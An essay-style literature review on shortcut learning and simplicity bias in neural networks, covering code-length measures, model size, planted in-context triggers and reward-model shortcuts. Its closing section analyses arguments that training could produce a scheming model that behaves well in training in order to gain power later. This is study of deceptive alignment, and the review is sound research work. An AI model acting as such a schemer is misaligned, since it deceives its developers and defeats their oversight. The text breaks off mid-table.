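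This is a problem for the simplest version of the account, in which linguistic features keep getting easier to extract until they overtake surface features. Two explanations remain. Surface features might become harder to extract late in pretraining. In the invented example, the preference would change if the surface feature's code length rose from 100 bits to 130 while the linguistic feature's stayed at 120. Or the two code lengths might already be nearly equal, so that a small late fall in the linguistic one is enough. The two studies can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because Zhang and colleagues measured only linguistic features and Warstadt and colleagues did not measure code length. It is therefore an inference that relative ease of extraction explains the late change.

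The method may also have hidden a late improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the total code length mostly followed the error of the final probe, which would mask changes in how quickly the probe learned. The part of the code length that describes the probe began to fall on many tasks, but not all, at large amounts of pretraining. The two studies also used different tasks, and their models differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. Warstadt and colleagues considered smaller networks for the smaller datasets, and RoBERTa-base had also learned from news and web pages.

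Most models in the Warstadt study made little use of sentence length, even after limited pretraining. This fits the relative account poorly, because length was one of the easier spurious features to extract in many of Lovering and colleagues' datasets. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different sentences, but measuring ease of extraction directly could resolve the mismatch.

### Predicting when a network will switch

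The evidence so far concerns rankings, whereas Marty and colleagues predict the amount of training data at which a learner should switch from one rule to another. Their two-part total is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus N times its excess bits per example, where N is the number of examples and excess bits are those not due to unavoidable randomness in the labels. As before, the target rule has the lower total once N exceeds the difference between the two rules' description lengths divided by the bits the target rule saves per example.

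Suppose the shortcut takes 20 bits to state and the target rule takes 2,000, a gap of 1,980 bits. The target rule has no excess bits per example, and the shortcut has 0.1, roughly what a 1.3% error rate adds. The target rule then gives the shorter total description after 1,980 ÷ 0.1 = 19,800 examples. If a learner already has features that reduce the target rule to 60 bits, the gap is 40 bits and the target rule needs only 400 examples. Given the same 1,000 training examples, a learner without those features would adopt the shortcut, and a learner with them would adopt the target rule.

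The same formula suggests that counterexamples matter so much in the language experiments because they increase the number of extra bits the shortcut needs. In a set of 2,000 examples like those of Lovering and colleagues, the shortcut needs about 21 extra bits in total when counterexamples make up 0.1% of the set, about 140 at 1%, and about 750 at 10%. A model should therefore adopt a target whose code length is 100 bits longer than the shortcut's at 1% but not at 0.1%. The difference between the two code lengths should then predict the counterevidence needed, and it did so about as well as the ratio (−0.84 for BERT and −0.74 for T5). However, Lovering and colleagues tested only the ranking, not whether the shares themselves match such a calculation.

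Marty and colleagues compared predicted and observed values. The model's task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Each image belonged to one of two groups, which they call environments. In one environment low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed. Each image also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, taken from a different set of random patterns in each environment.

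In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same environment and none had the watermark. Colour was a simple rule that was right 75% of the time and required about 0.81 extra bits per image, while the shape of the digit was always right. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more.

In the other experiment, the environments were the same size, so colour alone did not predict the label. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. The watermark identified the environment, and therefore how colour related to the label there. Watermark and colour together determined the label exactly, but a network had to memorize 100 patterns to use them. This is the setting in which networks moved from shape to the watermark as the data grew. More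 data had brought back reliance on an unreliable cue, since the watermark would be useless in a new environment.

To predict these switches, Marty and colleagues measured each rule's code length with prequential coding on a separate dataset. They then trained new networks on the mixed data and recorded the dataset size at which the networks' main feature changed. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and lay close to the line where the two are equal. The closeness matters more than the correlation, because predictions that were ten times too high everywhere could still correlate perfectly. The main mismatch was that the theory predicts a sudden switch, while real networks switched gradually and used both features for a while.

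These networks had only two hidden layers and no pretraining, so the suggestion by Marty and colleagues that pretraining shortens the code length of the robust rule is untested. They say they kept the task so small because measuring a code length requires training a network from scratch many times.

If they are right, pretraining might also reduce the number of bits needed to describe complicated spurious rules. Suppose such a rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe than the digit rule but saves 0.61 bits per image. It would replace the digit rule at about 4,900 images. If pretraining reduced the difference to 600 bits, the switch would happen at about 980. A pretrained model could then drop the simple shortcut and adopt the complicated one with fewer images.

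### Whether the measure is circular

A sceptic could call the account circular. If a rule counts as simple for a model because the model learned it, then "models learn the rules that are simple for them" is true by definition and predicts nothing.

Inferring a rule's complexity from whether a model adopts it is circular. For example, Bandel and colleagues found that larger models rely less on word overlap. Concluding from this that the target rule must be simpler for larger models only restates the finding. A measure of ease of extraction is informative only if researchers take it before they know which rule the model will adopt, and on data where the two rules don't compete.

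Lovering and colleagues and Marty and colleagues both mostly met that condition. Their predictions could have failed, and some were poor, such as those for GPT-2. Still, the code length and the outcome both come from training the same kind of network, so we should expect some relationship between them. The experiments establish the modest claim that when a network learns a feature quickly in isolation, it tends to rely on that feature when another is also present.

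*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's availability (how easily a network can pick it up) from its predictivity (how well it predicts the label). In data where these could vary independently, deep networks relied on available features more than was statistically justified, and sometimes favored the more available feature over the more predictive one.

Other measures of availability do not separate how easy a feature is to learn from how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises as the shortcut agrees more often with the label, so a high value may not mean that the feature is easy to learn. The measure also failed in one test, which used a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds and a network without pretraining. It ranked one spurious label below the true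 label, even though the spurious label strongly influenced the network's predictions.

A feature that a probe can read from a network after training may still go unused, as with the birds in Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same on coloured digits, where they could recover the digit's shape from a network's representation with close to the best possible accuracy even when the network got 0% of the worst group right. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that a training method designed to protect the worst group helped mostly by weighting the features better in the last layer, and improved the features themselves little. A better way to predict whether a model will use a feature is to measure in advance how easily it can be extracted compared with a rival feature.

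### Two results from 2026

A spurious feature can do limited harm even when it is very easy to extract. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two language models, each with about a billion parameters, to classify sentences as positive or negative. In one set of runs, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The cue was present in 99% of the training examples.

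Probes could detect the speaker prefix almost perfectly, but the models trained with it scored 86.0% (Llama) and 88.2% (Gemma) on clean sentences, against 69.6% and 61.2% for the models trained with capitals. Singh concludes that what matters is whether a shortcut is entangled with the task, not whether it is decodable. He measures entanglement as the absolute cosine similarity between the direction one probe uses for the label and the direction another uses for the shortcut. At the end of training, it was 0.28 and 0.23 for capitals and below 0.01 for the prefix.

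At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. A clean sentence has no speaker prefix, so the model can't use that shortcut and has to rely on whatever else it learned. But every sentence has some pattern of capitals, and ordinary text is mostly lower case, which the models had learned to associate with positive sentences. The capitals shortcut therefore still applies to clean text, where it is often wrong. In a smaller run with 2,000 training examples, Llama's accuracy with capitals fell to 49.0%, about what it would get by labeling every sentence positive.

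The support for entanglement is also uneven. In a third task, based on word overlap, entanglement during training was in about the same range as for the speaker prefix, roughly 0.10 to 0.15 in Llama. When Singh penalized entanglement, accuracy on the shortcut-free tests rose for capitals and overlap but not for the prefix. The gain was exactly 10.0 points for both models on both tasks, which is odd enough that the result needs replication.

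Singh's study does not test relative extractability, because its probes measured accuracy during fine-tuning, not code length before it, and nobody compared how hard the prefix was to learn with how hard sentiment was to learn. The study does show that a high decodability score is not enough to predict harm.

Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, tested a broader measure, which scores how much structure a model learns from its pretraining data without reference to any task. OOD (out-of-distribution) data differ from the training data. Li built two sets of artificial sequences. One had a rich, repetitive background and few examples of the relation needed for the later task. The other had a plainer background and many examples of that relation.

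Li pretrained a small transformer on each set, froze it, and trained a probe to do the task. The score was higher for the set with the rich background in all three runs. But after Li changed the background, the model pretrained on the other set did better in two runs, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and about equally well in the third. When both sets had the same amount of task-relevant material and differed only in background, the score was still much higher for the set with the rich background, but average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

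Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity as a measure of learned structure, and Li presents the result as a limit on explanations based on such measures. But with network size fixed, Li's score is essentially the model's final loss on its pretraining data. Epiplexity estimates usually subtract that loss, so the experiment does not test them directly.

The result also does not undermine measures of particular rules. A code length for "these two tokens belong to the same group" would not depend on the background unless the background made that relation easier or harder to extract. Li's experiment is a good reason to measure the target rule and the shortcut directly, rather than how much a model has learned overall.

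### The missing comparison across model sizes

The original puzzle is about size, and here the evidence is thinnest. The closest measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which relates a probe's accuracy to the number of labels it learns from and the size of the model it reads. One of its formulas depends on the two only through

number of labels × √(number of parameters).

By this formula, a probe on a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get equally close to its best performance. This supports the idea that features become easier to extract as models grow. But the exponent for how probes improve with model size varied from 0.04 to 0.63 across 30 settings. If error falls as that power of size, a model ten times as large would cut error by 9% at the lowest exponent and 77% at the highest.

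That variation matters because larger models may make shortcuts easier to extract too. Suppose a larger model halves both code lengths in the earlier example, from 2,000 and 20 bits to 1,000 and 10. The ratio stays the same, so relative extractability predicts the same behaviour. But the difference falls from 1,980 bits to 990, so the crossover formula predicts that the larger model will need half as much data to adopt the target rule. Lovering and colleagues' results don't show which prediction is right, because the ratio and the difference fit their data about equally well.

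No study seems to have measured both how easily competing features can be extracted and how much the models rely on the shortcut across several sizes of one model family. Lovering and colleagues compared architectures rather than sizes. Bandel and colleagues compared sizes but did not measure extractability, and the work on safety probes did not measure shortcut use. The two RoBERTa studies come closest, because one measured preferences and the other measured code lengths in the same set of models. But those models were chosen to differ in the amount of pretraining text, and neither study measured how easy the surface features were to extract.

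## When larger models rely on shortcuts more, and rival explanations

Without a direct comparison across model sizes, we can test the account mainly against how large and small models behave. In several studies, larger models relied on shortcuts at least as much as smaller ones did.

### More capacity with the same features

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied models as they grow past the size needed to fit every training example. They used two tasks, Waterbirds and telling whether people in celebrity photographs had blond hair, which was much more common among women in the training data. They gave rare groups, such as blond men, extra weight in training so that every group counted equally.

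On the celebrity photographs, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, while networks wide enough to fit every training example misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, a model too small to fit the training data had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while models that did fit it had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average error still fell as models grew on both tasks.

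A large network can fit the rare examples by memorizing them. Sagawa and colleagues argue that such networks favour whichever solution requires the least memorizing. In one of their artificial datasets, the shortcut was right for 90% of 3,000 examples, so a network using it had to memorize about 300. The target features were so noisy that even the best rule based on them would get about 16% of the examples wrong, or about 480. The shortcut therefore required less memorizing, although the two features were equally easy to learn. In Marty and colleagues' two-part total, this difference comes from the corrections, not from stating the rule.

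Making all the groups the same size, by discarding examples from the larger ones, reversed the trend. On the celebrity photographs, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

The Waterbirds models all used the same features from a pretrained ResNet-18, and the larger models added more random combinations of those features. This gave them more capacity to memorize but no better representation of birds. Representation-relative complexity therefore gives no reason to expect larger models to improve, but explaining why they got worse also requires the argument about memorizing. This explanation was made after the results were known.

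The account implies that size should help more when larger models have better pretrained features. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found this pattern on Waterbirds and a language inference task in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Larger models did better on the worst group if they were pretrained, and no worse if they were trained from scratch. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18.

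On the celebrity photographs, however, size made little difference even with pretraining. The account is consistent with this if the target and spurious features both became simpler for larger models to represent, but nobody measured whether they did. Pham and colleagues also used ordinary training, without extra weight for rare groups, so pretraining is not the only difference from the 2020 study. Ordinary training can encourage a model to use a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in a regression setting, relying on one can reduce error on new data like the training data.

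### Shortcuts planted in prompts

A language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted a shortcut in such examples by adding a trigger, either a common word or a sentence such as "This is a shortcut", to those with one label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label, so a model that followed the trigger would get them wrong.

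They tested OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on three sentiment tasks and one offensive-language task. The table shows their results averaged over the four tasks.

| OPT model | Accuracy with no trigger (%) | With misleading word (%) | With misleading sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 77.3 | 51.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 77.4 | 57.3 |
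| 13 billion | 90.0 | 71.1 | 57.1 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use planted shortcuts. For the word shortcut, the evidence comes mainly from the largest model, which lost 18.9 points, while the others lost 5.4 to 9.4. For the sentence shortcut, the loss barely changed with size, from 29.6 points in the smallest model to 32.9 in the largest. On product reviews, the sentence shortcut hurt the largest model least.

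They also tested two GPT-2 models. The smaller one was close to chance on the sentiment tasks before they added any trigger, so its small losses in most of the tests are weak evidence that it is robust.

Later work found that the effect of size can depend on the prompt. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested three LLaMA2-Chat models on HANS pairs. The table shows accuracy on pairs where word overlap misleads. The worked examples were ordinary inference items with no planted trigger.

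| Prompt | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| Three worked examples | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| Question, with step-by-step reasoning | 46.0% | 74.6% | 69.7% |
| Worked examples, with step-by-step reasoning | 34.9% | 51.1% | 66.2% |

With three worked examples, the largest model labeled nearly every pair with high overlap an entailment, so it got every pair right when the second sentence followed from the first and almost none right when it did not. When the examples included reasoning, the ranking of the three models reversed. The smallest model's 75.3% probably reflects little skill, since it scored only 40.2% on ordinary items with three possible answers. GPT-4 got at least 99.3% of the misleading pairs right with every kind of prompt.

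*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), lists several other studies in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts. It suggests that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from examples, including unwanted links. This fits the complexity account, because a link between a trigger and a label may be very simple for a model that is good at finding patterns in its prompt. Tang and colleagues found that one trigger among eight examples was enough to mislead the models. If scale simplifies the trigger rule more than it simplifies judging sentiment, larger models should follow the trigger more often. A stronger simplicity bias would then increase this tendency further, as in the odds example.

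So far, this too is an explanation after the fact. Researchers could train each model on neutral texts labelled only by the trigger, and count how many examples it needs to learn the link between trigger and label. They could do the same for sentiment, using texts without the trigger, and then predict which rule each model will follow when both are present.

The results from Yuan and colleagues also complicate the idea of a fixed representation. The 70-billion-parameter model had the same weights in every row of the table, but its accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 69.7%. For in-context learning, the complexity of a rule has to be measured relative to what the model computes from a particular prompt, including any reasoning it writes out.

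### Reward models that ignore the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that score answers to questions about images. Developers use such scores to train better models or select better answers. The researchers trained separate reward models on three datasets of preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on test items from the dataset a model was trained on and 68.1% on items from the other two.

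The models were relying heavily on the wording of the answers. Removing the images from both training and testing reduced accuracy on the same dataset by only 1.2 points. In one dataset, POVID, the rejected answers were good answers with false details inserted. A model could learn that irrelevant descriptions mark a bad answer without looking at the image.

To measure this reliance, Li and colleagues split the items from the other datasets by whether a text-only model judged them correctly. On average, the full models were 39.5 points less accurate on the items the text-only model got wrong.

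Among models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones were more accurate overall, but all three did badly when trained on POVID and tested on a dataset called RLHF-V. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The text rule was almost perfect on POVID, so using the image could barely improve training accuracy for a model of any size.

The complexity account suggests making the relevant visual features easier to extract. Li and colleagues did something close to this by dividing each image into more pieces, which gave the model finer detail. Accuracy on the other datasets generally rose for two of the three training sets, but going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced reliance on text. This is only a weak test of the account, because they did not measure how much easier the visual features became to extract.

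Giving more weight to training examples that a text-only model found hard worked better. It raised average accuracy on the other datasets by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points for the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The largest model therefore gained the most from emphasis on examples where the shortcut fails. In the 2020 study, extra weight for rare groups did not help large networks, possibly because those networks trained until they made no errors, at which point the weights no longer affected the solution. The reward models made only one pass through the data.

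### Mixed results from larger comparisons

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models that process images and text. Larger models lost their advantage on datasets with more complex biases. The amount and quality of training data were more consistently related to worst-group accuracy than model size was.

Studies of fine-tuned language models show no clear trend either. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted spurious features in 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models may be more robust but call the evidence inconclusive.

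*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied accidental patterns in the data used to fine-tune the Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For example, the models learned to leave out an introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". All three models learned the patterns, but the smallest did so most consistently.

The complexity account is compatible with these results and with the fall in robustness in the largest Qwen2.5 model, because scale can make shortcuts simpler for a model too. But unless someone measures in advance how complex the shortcut and its alternatives are for each model, the account is compatible with any effect of size.

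### Learning more from rare counterexamples

The main rival explanation is that larger models may just learn more from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. This explanation does not require the target rule to become simpler.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found strong evidence that such examples matter. Their training data had 393,000 inference pairs, including 727 in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first, but the second did not follow. After up to 20 passes through the data, accuracy on HANS was 62.5% for BERT-base and 71.4% for BERT-large, and 74.1% for RoBERTa-base and 77.1% for RoBERTa-large.

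They then removed the non-entailment pairs with the most overlap and retrained the models. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

Pretraining apparently did not make the target rule simpler than the overlap rule for most of these models, because if it had, they should have adopted the target rule even without counterexamples. But pretraining could still have made the target rule simpler than it was before, which would explain why so few counterexamples were enough.

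The Quora paraphrase training data contained 247 comparable counterexamples, but larger models improved little on misleading pairs. Tu and colleagues therefore trained models directly on each kind of misleading pair. The models quickly reached 100% on the inference pairs but needed nearly 12,000 paraphrase pairs to reach about 90%. This suggests that how much a counterexample helps depends on its pattern's extractability, or how easily models can learn it.

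Bandel and colleagues' finding that larger models are better at predicting unusual text also fits the rival explanation. A newer study proposes a mechanism. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, first analysed a simple network that learns several tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features. The best use of that room is to keep the features with the highest utility:

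utility = how often the task appears × how strongly the feature matters to the task.

Suppose a common task makes up 50% of the data and has features with strengths 1, 0.25 and 0.11. Their utilities are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.055. A rare task makes up 5% of the data and has one feature with strength 1, so its utility is 0.05. A network with room for three features uses all three for the common task. A network with room for four can also learn the rare task, even though the task is no simpler than before.

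Small networks also have trouble retaining rare features during training. Each rare example moves the parameters towards the rare feature, but updates from common tasks undo the change before the next rare example arrives. Huang and colleagues tested this by presenting the rare examples in widely spaced bursts while keeping their total number fixed. Between bursts, narrow networks lost most of what they had learned, while wide ones kept more of it and built on it at the next burst.

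They found a similar pattern in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. During pretraining, they inserted examples of two invented tasks, one based on comparing items in a hidden order and the other on modular addition. Larger models could learn the tasks when the examples appeared less often, and they did well on pairs left out of training, so they were not just memorizing.

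The study is good evidence that size helps models learn rare patterns, but it did not test whether models learn those patterns when a shortcut is also available. It also concerns pretraining, whereas the counterexamples in most shortcut studies appear in fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues say their explanation is one of several that may all be partly right. Their larger OLMo models also represented more of the features needed for the tasks, so rules the models learn later from those features could be simpler.

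### When fewer counterexamples work better

More counterexamples do not always help. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers on lists of five numbers. The target rule was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the two agreed in training and trained each model from 30 random starting points. The table shows how often a model got every misleading test item right at some point.

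| Training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The larger model did best with about 1,600 counterexamples and worst with about 8,200. Chou and Hoang suggest that this model first learns the shortcut so well that the examples that agree with it almost stop changing the parameters, which they call shortcut saturation. The counterexamples then dominate training. At 90% agreement, their effect on the parameters was about 17 times as strong as that of the other examples in the larger model, and about 9 times as strong in the smaller one. Only the larger model usually went on to learn the target rule.

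This supports the idea that larger models can make better use of counterexamples, but it conflicts with the assumption that more counterexamples should help. It is also hard to explain with the two-part total. At 50% agreement the shortcut carries no information, so the target rule should have its greatest advantage, yet the larger model never learned it. The total measures which rule gives the shorter description, but it doesn't predict whether training will find that rule.

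Chou and Hoang note that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational. The models were tiny and not pretrained, and the size at which imbalance began to help varied between tasks.

### Why the two explanations overlap

A cheaper target rule also needs fewer counterexamples, so both explanations predict that larger models will often do better with the same data. A rough formula shows why:

counterexamples needed ≈ extra bits for the target rule ÷ (bits saved per counterexample × share retained).

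The share retained is the fraction of what a model learns from each counterexample that remains at the end of training. Suppose the target rule takes 600 bits more than the shortcut, each counterexample saves 6 bits, and a small model retains half of what it learns. The small model then needs 200 counterexamples to adopt the target rule. A larger model needs only 100 if it retains everything, or if it retains half but has features that reduce the difference to 300 bits. With 150 counterexamples, both larger models would adopt the target rule and the small one would not.

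The explanations' predictions differ most clearly when the training data has no counterexamples to the shortcut. Better retention of counterexamples can't help then, but a model should still adopt the target rule if that rule is simpler for it than the shortcut. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-base often chose the linguistic rule without seeing any counterexamples, which is hard to explain by retention during fine-tuning. But the experiments varied the amount of pretraining text, not model size.

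Measuring code length does not automatically tell the explanations apart either. Lovering and colleagues measured it by training the whole network, so a network that retains more from each example would have a shorter code length even if its initial features were no better.

### A test that could separate them

A better test would use a family of models, such as Pythia, whose different sizes were all pretrained on the same text. Researchers would fine-tune them on the same examples and counterexamples, in the same order. Before fine-tuning, they would measure the code lengths of the target rule and the shortcut, using separate data for each. To keep differences in retention out of this measurement, they would hold each model's features fixed and read them with probes of the same size.

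They would then change extractability directly. For the word-overlap shortcut, they could briefly train a small model to identify who did what to whom, using sentences in which overlap gives no clue to the answer. They would try to make the small model's code length for the target rule match the large model's, without changing its code length for the shortcut. As a control, another copy of the small model would get the same amount of unrelated training.

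| Change | Prediction if a cheaper target rule explains the effect of size | Prediction if better use of counterexamples explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Match both code lengths in the small and large models | The difference in shortcut use mostly disappears | The large model keeps most of its advantage |
| Present the same counterexamples in more widely spaced bursts | Little change at any size | Small models get worse, and large ones change less |
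| Remove all counterexamples | Models still adopt the target rule if it is the cheaper one | Larger models lose their advantage |

The extra training might also make the small model better at learning from rare examples in general. Researchers could check this by adding an unrelated rare pattern to the fine-tuning data and seeing whether the small model learned it more easily than the control did. They would also need many runs of each model, since accuracy on misleading pairs can vary widely from run to run. If matching the code lengths removed only part of the difference between small and large models, that would suggest both explanations are partly right.

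## Which notion of simplicity bears on the goals a model adopts

The rules compared so far assign labels to pictures or sentences, but more than one goal can also be consistent with a model's training. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Both goals earned full reward in training, so the reward alone did not determine which one the agent learned.

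Moving the coin would show which of these two goals a model has, but scheming is harder to detect this way. A scheming model, which Hubinger calls deceptively aligned, behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A capable schemer would try to do exactly what training rewards, so it could behave just like a model with the intended goal. Predicting which of the two training will produce then depends on what the learner favours besides reward, and the usual candidate is simplicity.

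### A world model, a planner and a goal

Hubinger compares three models that all behave perfectly in training, and likens each to a person who follows the Bible. The first has the developers' goal built in, like Jesus, who already wants what God wants. The second aims to find out what the developers want and do it, like Martin Luther, who wants to find out what the Bible asks of him and do that. The third schemes for the sake of an unrelated long-term goal, like Blaise Pascal, who follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

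To compare the three, he treats a model as a sum of parts:

complexity of the model = world model + optimization procedure + goal.

The world model is what the model knows about how things work, and the optimization procedure is how it finds actions that achieve a goal. Hubinger assumes that all three models need the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the last term, the goal, differs. A built-in goal has to include everything the developers want. A goal of finding out what they want has to include whose wishes count and where to look for them. A schemer can have whatever long-term goal is simplest, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If the developers' aim is complicated enough, the schemer has the shortest description.

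The schemer still needs information about what its developers want. Hubinger argues that this takes extra computing time but not a longer description, because the schemer can infer the right behaviour from its world model each time it acts. He also assumes low path dependence, meaning that training ends in much the same place regardless of the order in which the model learns things.

### What "simpler" can mean

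In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) finds discussions of this kind too vague about simplicity and separates several meanings. One, which Hubinger mostly uses, is the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. That length depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits the difference between languages to a constant, but Carlsmith doubts that the constant is always small enough to ignore.

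He prefers to count the parameters that the network uses to carry out the algorithm. The network has a limited number of parameters, so an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other tasks, which could raise the reward. Training might therefore favour simple algorithms, though it is hard to say exactly which parameters an algorithm uses.

Some writers also use "simpler" to mean "more probable". Suppose a murderer is equally likely to be any of a town's thousand people. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", so one could call it simpler. But in this sense, the claim that training favours simple goals is true by definition and can't help to predict which goals those are. Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by using compression to measure complexity separately from probability.

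Carlsmith also doubts that a preference for simple functions carries over to goals. Such a preference may help networks predict the world because many real patterns are simple. But there is no correct goal for a simple goal to match, unless some form of moral realism is true. A learner could still favour simple goals because it favours simplicity in general, but this is a further assumption.

### The extra cost of a goal

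How many parameters a complicated goal adds also depends on what the model already knows. Carlsmith first estimates the full number of parameters needed to represent a concept such as honesty. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, for concepts about as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. A schemer that did without the concept would save no more than that.

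To behave well in training, however, a capable schemer has to understand honesty, reward and the developers' goal about as well as any other model does. The relevant measure is therefore the extra information needed to make one of these concepts guide the model's actions. In the notation used earlier, with G for the goal and W for the world model, this is K(G | W) and not K(G). Hubinger's sum counts much of the same information twice if it includes the full description of the developers' goal on top of a world model that already contains it.

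In an invented example, describing what the developers want from scratch takes 100,000 bits, and describing paperclips takes 1,000. A schemer that wants paperclips has a 99,000-bit advantage if the model must build its goal from scratch, but that advantage disappears if both concepts are already in the world model and selecting either takes about 15 bits.

Hubinger himself discusses goals of this kind, which he calls pointers. A pointer selects something already in the world model, without describing it again. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but for someone who has learned both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing it takes more machinery than pursuing pleasure.

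Robert Kirk makes a related objection in a comment on Hubinger's talk. A schemer plans to do well in training, so it already needs some way to refer to what training rewards, and a model with the intended goal could use the same reference as its goal. Kirk also questions whether a long-term goal is as simple as it sounds, since the world model and the planner must handle long time spans.

Hubinger replies to the general idea of pointers by arguing that the right one is hard to specify. A model might point to whatever a certain computer records, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. He compares it to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother, which usually works but fails if a human raised it. This difficulty is real, but it depends mainly on whether the model has a concept that matches the intended goal. If it does, the pointer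 can be short. If it doesn't, the goal has to be built from several concepts, and a nearby concept that matches the goal only in training may be simpler to point to.

### The 50-bit bound

Pointers could still differ in length. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts, with pleasure at position 15 and *wabi-sabi* at position 125,355. In binary, 15 takes 4 digits and 125,355 takes 17. If the intended goal were at position 12,634 and reward at 35,364, their positions would take 14 and 16 digits. A schemer can use almost any long-term goal, so its goal could come from the first hundred positions, which take at most 7 digits.

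This is probably the best version of the simplicity argument for scheming, because it survives the move to conditional complexity. Schemers have more goals to choose from, and the cheapest of many is likely to be cheaper than one particular goal. But the savings are small in absolute terms. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts that could become goals, about 10^15. One can give each of them a different string of 50 binary digits, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If a bit takes one parameter, the largest saving is

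50 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 1/20,000,000,000

of a trillion-parameter model, or one twenty-billionth.

A count of 2^50 concepts is generous. A trillion parameters could not store that many separately, since each parameter would have to hold more than a thousand, so most concepts would have to be combinations of others. With 10,000 concepts, 14 bits would be enough to identify one.

The other assumptions are less secure. The limit of 50 bits applies to the average under an efficient code, and Carlsmith assumes that the goal that needs the fewest bits, among those that earn full reward without scheming, needs about the average. A network's actual code could need many more bits for that goal. The goal may also combine many concepts. If it combined 1,000 of them at 50 bits each, it would take 50,000 bits, which is still only one twenty-millionth of the model.

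It is also unclear whether a bit takes one parameter. Networks often seem to represent a concept as a direction, a particular pattern across all the units of a layer. In a layer with 10,000 units, connecting one direction to the part of the network that chooses actions could take 10,000 parameters. But that number would be roughly the same for any concept, so it would mostly cancel when we compare two goals. The bound is therefore a fairly robust limit on how much capacity a simpler goal saves, provided the model already has the concepts it needs.

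Needing slightly less capacity could still make a goal much more likely. In the earlier odds formula, a goal that takes d more bits than its rival is less likely by a factor of 2^(βd), where β is the strength of the simplicity bias.

| Extra bits for the intended goal | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds against it, β = 0.1 | Odds against it, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 500 billion | 1.15 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
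| 10 | 1 in 100 billion | 2 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 50 | 1 in 20 billion | 32 to 1 | about 10^15 to 1 |

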